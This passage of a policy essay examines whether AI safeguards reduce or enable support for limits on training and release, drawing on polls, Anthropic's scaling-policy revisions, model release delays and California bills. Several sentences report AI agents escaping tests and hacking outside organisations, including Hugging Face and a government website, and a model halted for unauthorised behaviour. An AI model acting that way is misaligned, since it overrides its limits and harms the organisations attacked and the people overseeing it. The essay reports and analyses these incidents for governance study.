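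Verasight asked about a power to block releases, which is a clear upstream limit, without offering guardrails as an alternative. But "a risk" could mean anything from a small chance of bad advice to a catastrophe, and it is hard to object to blocking a system after someone has found it dangerous. The published results show only degrees of support and opposition, with no undecided respondents. Verasight did let people say they were unsure when it asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety. On that question, 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent chose AI companies and 35 percent were unsure.

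Differences in wording can easily hide an effect of a few points. The AI Policy Institute asked three questions about checks on models before release. Support was 59 percent for government testing focused on national security, 65 percent for a formal review process and 71 percent for a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems. Comparing polls that used different questions therefore couldn't show whether safeguards had changed support for such checks by 5 points.

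Asking the same question in different years avoids this problem, but it can't isolate the effect of safeguards. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the share of local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, while their views on specific policies, such as a tax on robots, hardly changed. Chatbots with usage policies and trained refusals came into wide use at about that time, so visible safeguards didn't prevent a large rise in support. They may have slowed the rise or helped to cause it, but the arrival of the chatbots themselves is a simpler explanation.

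### Trust in AI companies

Safeguards could reduce support for limits by making companies look trustworthy, but people don't trust the companies much to begin with. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43 percent of respondents said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent said both motives mattered equally, and a third didn't know enough to judge.

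Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, but 56 percent didn't feel familiar enough with the situation to answer. Only about half of the sample had heard of Claude, and 9 percent had used it in the past month. Specialists closely followed the argument over Fable 5's safeguards that month, but most Americans probably knew too little about it for an announcement to reassure them.

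People who trust AI companies are less supportive of limits on AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults from the AIMS series. They measured trust in AI companies by asking whether people trusted the companies in general, whether they thought the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought an AI's creators could control all its present and future versions. They measured support for a slowdown by asking about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development, and support for bans by asking about bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

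Each increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.11 in support for bans. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. These figures are adjusted for demographic differences, trust in government and trust in AI itself. On the original seven-point scales, people whose trust was 1.8 points higher rated their support for a slowdown about 0.4 points lower.

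Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust AI companies may expect them to introduce safeguards voluntarily, which would make government intervention seem less necessary. This is the crowding-out argument, but the survey didn't ask people what they knew about safeguards. Trust may also result from people's other views. Those who dislike regulation, or who were never afraid of AI, may be more willing to say they trust the companies.

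Even if trust does reduce support for a slowdown, safeguards would have to raise trust a great deal to have much effect. If a well-publicised filter raised average trust by half a point on the seven-point scale, and the whole link between trust and support were causal, support would fall by only about a tenth of a point.

The link between trusting AI companies and wanting fewer limits weakened when Bullock and colleagues controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was. It fell by about half for a slowdown, from 0.27 to 0.14 standard deviations, and disappeared for bans. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor. An increase of one standard deviation went with a rise of 0.49 in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans. One explanation is that people who trust the companies see less danger and therefore want fewer limits. If so, holding perceived risk constant removes part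 of the effect of trust. But a third factor, such as general optimism about technology, could also make people trust companies, worry less and oppose limits.

The seven-country study found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Two differences between the analyses could explain why this seems to contradict Bullock and colleagues. The seven-country analysis held perceived risk constant, and when Bullock and colleagues did the same, they also found no link between trust and support for bans. The seven-country study also measured trust as general confidence in technology companies, which is weak evidence of whether a person thinks AI developers put safety before profit.

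The studies measured different outcomes as well. Someone who trusts AI companies can readily agree that AI requires regulation, because the companies often say so, but may resist a law that slows them down. Trust would then have little effect on support for regulation in general but a clearer effect on support for a slowdown. The ban results don't fit this explanation well, because a ban is stricter than a slowdown, yet support for it was less strongly linked to trust. The studies also took place more than two years apart and mostly in different countries, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

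Trust in government showed the opposite pattern in the 2023 data. People who trusted government more were more supportive of both slowdowns and bans, even after Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. Safeguards that a government has tested could therefore either raise or lower support for limits. More people might believe in them than in safeguards that only the company vouches for, but competent testing may also persuade people that the government could run a licensing system.

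### What experiments have tested

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers told a random group of people about filters, monitoring or usage policies on AI models and then measured their support for a pause, a licence or a ban on release. The direct effect of AI safeguards on support for such limits is therefore still unmeasured.

In two experiments described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), reading a short text about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for stopping AI development altogether. In one experiment's comparison group, which didn't read about these uses, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban.

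The participants didn't choose what to read, so this is better evidence than the surveys provide that perceived harm affects support for limits on training and release. But they read about harm without a remedy, whereas news of a filter describes both a danger and a response to it.

The nearest thing to a direct test is a survey on a different subject, AI that might have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed published AI researchers and members of the American public in May 2024. They described a technology company's advanced AI project and asked respondents to imagine that they believed the system had such experiences. Respondents were randomly told that safeguards were in place, that there were none, or nothing about safeguards.

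| Information about safeguards | Public supporting the project | AI researchers supporting the project |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 42% | 54% |
| No safeguards | 21% | 22% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 56% |

Dreksler and colleagues found that learning there were no safeguards halved support among the public and cut it even more among researchers. Learning that there were safeguards made little difference compared with learning nothing. With both groups combined, that difference was not significant, while support was about one point lower on a five-point scale without safeguards than with them.

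People may assume that a serious company has safeguards on its chatbots unless they hear otherwise. If so, announcing another filter would reassure few of them, but news that a company had released a powerful model without filters could alarm them. Safeguards could then be reducing demand for limits even though no single announcement has a visible effect. An experiment that compared an announcement with no announcement would not detect this.

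This result is weak evidence about whether filters reduce support for upstream limits. The safeguards in the experiment were meant to protect the AI from suffering, whereas filters protect people from misuse of AI. A company's promise to prevent suffering may satisfy someone who objects to the company causing it, but someone who fears a cyberattack has to consider whether the filter works and whether attackers could use another model instead.

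Dreksler and colleagues also measured support for a project, not a law. A person who approves of a project because it has safeguards may want a licensing system that requires them of every other project. Another may approve for the same reason and conclude that no law is necessary. Both would give the same answer in this experiment, although safeguards would have had opposite effects on their support for limits on training and release.

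## What companies did once they had safeguards

AI companies' decisions can show how they respond to safeguards in a way that surveys can't. Several times a year, a leading developer decides what to train next and who may use the result. Good safeguards could make it more willing to go ahead because it feels protected, or more willing to hold back because it has told the public what adequate protection looks like and doesn't yet have it for the next model. Anthropic's record from 2023 to 2026 contains examples of both. The public release dates of its strongest models depended largely on the state of its filters, and unfinished filters delayed some releases by weeks or months. Filters seem to have affected its training decisions much less.

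### The if-then rule of 2023

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built on *if-then commitments*, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability. In a post about a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon, which would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. ASL-4 and above were largely undefined.

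Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, the promise covered both developing and deploying models. It was therefore an upstream limit that the company had placed on itself, though finishing the safeguards would lift it.

Suppose a rule requires a company to have certain safeguards before it releases a model, and the company finishes the model in January and the safeguards in May. The rule delayed the release by four months, because without it the company would have released the model in January. The safeguards also made the release possible, because a company following the rule would not have released the model without them.

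How much the rule restricts a company depends on how hard the safeguards are to build and who judges compliance. The rule never stops anything if the safeguards are always ready before the model, but it amounts to a ban if they take years. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and it could rewrite the policy.

The policy also contained an exception. At first, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, went much further. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, so the promise to pause now depended on what other companies did. Anthropic would then also press the US government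 to regulate.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers that block information about weapons of mass destruction and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*, more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but added the safeguards as a precaution because of the model's extensive knowledge of such weapons. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not get them.

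Here the safeguards seem to have served as permission to release the model. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had said that someone might be able to use it to make something like COVID, and the company still sold it to the public, with filters. The policy may also have restricted the terms of the release, but it didn't visibly delay it. In its later assessment, Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers and doesn't mention a delay. The policy may not deserve even that credit, since a company that feared a scandal or a lawsuit might have built bioweapon filters without one. Some of Anthropic's competitors later built similar filters.

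Anthropic had also changed the rule before it applied. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Opus 4 without the detailed definition. Anthropic answered that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, two months before the release. On May 14, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by jailbreaking it than by stealing it.

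That argument may well be right, and other revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding thresholds for models that speed up AI research. But if a company can redefine adequate safeguards shortly before it needs them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it improved its safeguards enough to meet the rule or relaxed the rule to fit them.

### The end of the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause. It kept its safeguards and committed to maintaining at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. This looks a lot like crowding out inside a company, since Anthropic built safeguards, found that they worked without being too burdensome, and then gave up the stricter limit.

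Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep hackers working for a government from stealing its weights, and made that a recommendation for the whole industry. This supports the explanation, because if safeguards had simply replaced the pause, we would expect Anthropic to have kept its promises about future safeguards and dropped only the promise to pause. Instead it kept the safeguards it had already built and could afford, and withdrew expensive promises both to pause and to add safeguards.

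Safeguards may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would let it show its evidence to governments and other companies and urge them to act too. The company says this plan mostly failed because it was unclear whether a model had reached one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

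When in doubt, Anthropic added the safeguards and carried on. That was probably the right choice for safety, but it meant the company never had to pause and publicly explain why. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the problem that no company wants to slow down alone. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then deploying the model anyway would not get the same reaction. On this view, the main political drawback of good safeguards is that they prevent the dramatic event that might have led to a law.

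Nobody can observe what such a pause would have done. It might have alarmed Congress, or convinced it that a company willing to stop by itself didn't need a law. Williams and Freund also say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anthropic blames slow federal action on a political climate that put competitiveness and growth first, and doesn't suggest that its safeguards had reassured anyone.

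Other hopes for the policy did come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Several governments have since required developers to publish such frameworks. The practice of writing down risks and safeguards spread most readily. Williams and Freund worry that some companies will now cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially promises to delay a release.

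### The defence of version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had already defended revisable commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. He argued that because research on AI risk could take decades to mature, companies should try out rough rules, find the problems and fix them. He suggested that critics pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

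Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026. That is a good record if the standard is how often a policy is revised, but it doesn't show whether the policy is getting better at restraining the company. A software company soon learns from customer complaints that its product has failed, whereas a company that drops a promise to pause may not find out that it needed the promise until after a disaster.

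A stronger argument for version 3.0 is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model fell just short of a high threshold, because declaring that it had crossed one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty makes it easier to be frank about risk. Karnofsky also maintained that no company could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft, and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Supporters of such policies saw company practices as a fallback in that case. The practices could serve as a minimum for the law if governments became willing to act, and might otherwise be the best protection available.

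Williams and Freund started out quite negative but came to agree with much of this, and ended up preferring honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still object that if the real problem is that companies can't slow down alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. They also think it could have made less demanding promises on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

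The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. Neither duty applies in an ordinary close race between companies with uneven protections. Under a provision added in April, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the decision is left to the company.

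### Mythos and the wait for filters

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day it published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to hold models back and removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Rewriting the whole policy must have taken much longer than a day, so the shared date doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the promise for the sake of Mythos. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its most alarming model so far, to selected partners because of its hacking ability, although it no longer promised to hold models back.

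A company's caution, then, doesn't depend only on its written rules. Anthropic had acted similarly in 2022, before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided to keep testing the first Claude instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race Amodei had hoped not to start began anyway.

Anthropic said from the start that wider access to Mythos would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In late May it was still saying that models of this class needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release, and that it was making swift progress on them (9to5Mac, 2026). It released Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable models, with their safeguards,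 to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

This is good evidence that the filters allowed the company to go ahead with release, though it comes from the company's account of its own motives. There is also evidence that the need for safeguards delayed release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026) reports a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but made none generally available until June. He thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because Anthropic tests every model before release. The nine weeks between the restricted launch in April and the public one in June are a safer estimate of how long the company waited for safeguards.

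Defenders also made progress in those nine weeks. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, saw the restriction mainly as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 original partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Even without better filters, a public release would therefore have been somewhat less dangerous in June than in April, because defenders had begun to find flaws before attackers could use them.

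Anthropic also had financial and competitive reasons to release the model as soon as it could defend doing so. Fable 5 cost customers twice as much as the company's Opus models, and a lead of a few months loses value every week. By October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. These pressures explain why the company wanted to release the model in June, but not why it waited until then, since the same pressures existed in April.

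### One model on two sets of terms

The November releases allow a better comparison, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. The model's capability, the competition, Anthropic's reputation and its approaching stock market listing were the same for both. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which has strict filters, to the general public, and limited Mythos 5.2, which lacks them, to organisations it had approved.

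So Anthropic treats filters as a condition of general access to a model of this kind. The comparison can't show what Anthropic would have done if it couldn't have built them. It might have offered only the restricted version, or released the model to everyone with weaker protection and a longer usage policy. The two versions also serve different customers. Security researchers need the functions that Fable blocks, so Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to offer something like Mythos in any case.

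Access to the less restricted version has also widened, from the first partners in April to the verification programmes of November. Help Net Security reports that Claude's business customers could use Mythos 5.2 through a security product without joining the programme for cyber defenders. Account checks made wider access possible for this group, as filters had for the public, and use increased after each new control was introduced.

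The filters also barely reduce the model's other abilities. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. That is good for customers, but it means that a filter for two dangerous subjects allows the public to use nearly everything else a much stronger model can do. If the stronger model is also dangerous in other subjects, the filter has made possible a release whose dangers it only partly covers. This is how risk compensation would happen, although nothing in the November releases shows that total risk went up.

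### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. Amodei's essay describes several measures, which some of the coverage conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

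In a separate decision, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The six weeks apply to training, although Johnson describes them as a delay to the release. The hold on releases has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers are good enough.

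The release hold is the clearest case in Anthropic's record of limiting a release after it had safeguards. The company had just called Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as the previous version's, but it decided that a more capable model needed better ones. If having safeguards simply made Anthropic readier to release, it would be expected to put the same filters on the next model and sell it. But the hold also amounts to conditional approval, since Anthropic has said exactly which improvement will end it. Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gives up by waiting. It gives up a lot if a finished model is sitting unused, but almost nothing if the model would have needed those weeks anyway.

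Misuse filters can't explain the training delay, because they don't apply to a model that hasn't been trained yet. Anthropic used the time for measures against dangers other than misuse. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring and was moving well over 100 to that work. It had also set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

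These measures follow a looser form of the old if-then logic. The company pauses training until it is satisfied that security and alignment have improved. Amodei had defined pacing similarly in his September essay, as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn from current models what can go wrong. On his argument, a slowdown is more useful when companies can use the time to improve safeguards. This makes safeguards and slowdowns complements in risk, which may be the best reason to expect a company that works hard on safety to favour some limits on training.

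But this kind of support for limits does not extend to stopping. In the November essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover this in time. A developer that keeps improving its safeguards may always find it reasonable to think the next improvement will be enough.

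Several events other than progress on safeguards could explain the timing. AI agents from several companies had broken out of tests over the summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases, including Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the training delay, but he had cited the attack on Hugging Face in September as a main reason for slowing down. The research group METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

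METR's estimate also helps to show how large the delay is. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at twice the old speed, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, or about 1.8 times the previous year's total. The actual delay stops much less than all progress. It matters more against competitors, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

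Anthropic also had a stock offering to consider, and listed its shares on November 19. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the September essay as marketing for the offering, though he takes Amodei at his word. The timing fits that suspicion better for the essay than for the delays, which Anthropic announced 11 days after the listing, too late to help sell the new shares. Anthropic still had a reputation to protect with customers, employees and investors. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news could have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. If a delay of this size doesn't hurt a company's share price, it is weaker evidence that the company will accept serious losses for safety.

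### OpenAI and its competitors

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, follows a similar if-then logic. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to make sure that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

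The clause can let OpenAI loosen its rules because another company lacks safeguards. Its defenders can reasonably say that withholding a model protects few people once an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them, even if each follows its policy. By contrast, if a competitor introduces a much better protection at a comparable cost, Anthropic's current policy requires it to make a significant effort to match that protection, though it needn't delay a model until it has done so.

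KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The danger was the model's own behaviour, which a filter on users' requests does little to prevent. If better training or monitoring solved the problem, those measures would become the grounds for releasing the model.

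Again there are other explanations, any of which could have led a company with no safety framework to the same decision. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and another embarrassing incident would have hurt the company. Also on September 28, the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those it had earlier traced to OpenAI, though it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Amodei's proposal to slow down, so carrying on despite warnings from his own staff would have looked bad.

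Altman also followed Amodei in promising to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, and it happened within days or weeks. Mowshowitz calls the promise an excellent commitment but says neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

### Promises that companies made to the White House

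Anthropic and OpenAI get most of the attention, but they are probably not typical. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored a broader group of 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, beginning in 2023. The promises included testing models before release, protecting unpublished weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent.

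The promises concerned testing, safeguards and disclosure. A company had to test a new model before releasing it, but did not have to withhold one that did badly. It could therefore get a perfect score in the audit and still release every model it trained. The audit shows how far companies kept their promises, but it can't show whether the promised measures made them more or less willing to withhold a model.

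It does show that an industry-wide pledge can conceal large differences among companies. In the tuna experiments, support for a law fell most when the whole industry took part. Sixteen signatures on a list of commitments could look like that full participation even while half of the promised work was undone or undocumented.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A zero therefore means the company published no evidence that counted, and its actual protection could be much better.

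## Safeguards in lobbying and lawmaking

Safeguards can affect a law when someone cites them as a reason to pass or reject it. In 2024 Anthropic cited the immature science of safety testing as a reason to legislate lightly, but by June 2026 it was asking Congress to let the government block models based on such tests.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have put conditions on releasing AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

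In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) quote Amodei as arguing that lawmakers should avoid legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because the testing of AI models was still a young science. Anthropic didn't claim that its own safeguards made the bill unnecessary. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and to face penalties mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for failing to meet a state standard beforehand. The legislature adopted much of this, which weakened the bill, and Amodei then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

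The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions throughout the bill so that responsible developers could publish their models "with adequate mitigations". This request comes closer to offering safeguards in exchange for an exemption from a limit on release. It is a poor exchange if the mitigations are refusals trained into the model, because anyone with the weights can often remove them for little money.

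OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments, but its main reasons had little to do with safeguards. It wanted federal rules and thought the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is the crowding-out worry applied to an upstream limit instead of a filter. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting, but he didn't say in the message that companies were already careful enough.

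### Avoidance and change

Yew and Judge give the fullest account of how protective technology can weaken regulation. They use a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing programs were undermining copyright law. *Avoidance* reduces the burden of an existing law, either by making violations harder to detect or by finding conduct the law doesn't cover that has the same effect. *Change* secures a more favourable law. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying, and Yew and Judge add that technology can also bring it about.

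Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. A messaging company that encrypts conversations so that it can't read them protects its users, and also saves the cost of answering government requests for those conversations. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, may let a developer argue that privacy law doesn't apply. Yew and Judge also cite work on how developers could use federated learning to get around the computing-power thresholds in upstream limits. Federated learning spreads training across many machines and is usually presented as a way to protect privacy.

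In 2021 Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, except in prohibited, high-risk and certain other uses. The exemption followed Google's request, though many programmers and academics also wanted it.

Yew and Judge argue that companies describe their evaluations as rigorous when they promise, in their voluntary safety frameworks, to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, but describe the same science as young when a legislature considers binding rules. More research then seems to be the obvious next step, and that research makes the frameworks look more credible while legislation is delayed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

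The two descriptions can both be true. A company can reasonably add a precaution based on a test that is usually right, but a court needs stronger proof to fine the company. By 2026 Anthropic itself was complaining that its biology tests could neither establish a danger nor rule one out. But the argument that the science is immature won't go away on its own, because new models keep making old tests obsolete.

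Yew and Judge deliberately set aside the question of whether the technologies protect anyone, so their account is compatible with excellent safeguards. For example, a filter could stop nearly every attack on a service, and lobbyists could still cite it.

Their evidence also consists largely of company letters, policies and blog posts. These documents show how a company used an argument, but not that the argument changed a vote. Legislators read these letters alongside warnings about jobs and China, and lobbying often fails. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that he signed it.

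### The case for regulating uses

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought the state should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector can test the dialysis machine but could not certify the motor as safe in general.

The best case for this view is practical. A health regulator can measure how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, and it already employs people who know what an acceptable error rate is. It can apply the same standard to a tool built on a small model, an old model or a Chinese one. A domestic limit on training doesn't bind foreign developers, and a threshold based on computing power misses a small model built for a dangerous purpose. Rules about uses also leave harmless uses alone, so society gives up less for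 the protection.

These rules can also be strict. A ban on using AI to decide who gets bail, for example, would restrict companies more than many disclosure laws do. Someone who prefers such rules to a training limit isn't necessarily trying to avoid regulation.

Rules about how AI is used work badly when the harm doesn't come from a lawful user. A hospital will comply with a medical rule because it could lose its licence, but a criminal who builds a weapon is already breaking the law and probably won't be deterred by another one. Such rules also don't help when model weights are stolen. If an AI agent attacks an outside company during a developer's own test, there is no customer whose use the law could regulate.

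In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants strict testing of the most powerful models but worries that regulators of AI's applications will move too slowly. He notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get approved, and that AI could overwhelm drug regulators with promising candidates. He would like them to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. On this view, limiting dangerous models lets society be more relaxed about how people use the safe ones.

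Safeguards on deployed AI and limits on training and release are compatible in principle. They conflict when a bill trades one for the other, as in the House draft of June 2026, which would override state laws on developing models but leave states their authority over deployment.

### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Another group of proposals would reward safeguards directly. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get protection from some lawsuits over harm that customers do with their models. The original version of SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would similarly have let certified developers use their certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits.

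Whether this makes people safer depends on how well lawsuits work without it. Suppose a company's model will cause $100 million of expected damage without precautions. The precautions needed for a certificate cost $10 million and cut the expected damage to $60 million. A further precaution costs $5 million and would cut it to $40 million.

If courts made the company pay for all the damage, it would take both precautions, because each saves more than it costs. A certificate that protected it from all lawsuits would remove its reason to take the second, and damage would rise from $40 million to $60 million. But victims of AI misuse may rarely be able to prove who was at fault. If the company expects to pay only 15 percent of the damage, neither precaution is worth its cost to the company, and damage stays at $100 million. The certificate would then cost it $10 million and save it $15 million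 in lawsuits, so it would get certified, and damage would fall to $60 million.

The calculation assumes that certifiers are strict. Yew and Judge point out that credit rating agencies earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to be generous. Anthropic's legislative framework of June 2026 also relies partly on private evaluators. According to The Decoder, it would try to keep them strict by barring financial ties between evaluators and developers, and by setting up a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

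By November Amodei had also rejected the exchange, writing that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes the passage approvingly.

### Company safety frameworks become law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended more transparency. California then passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million.

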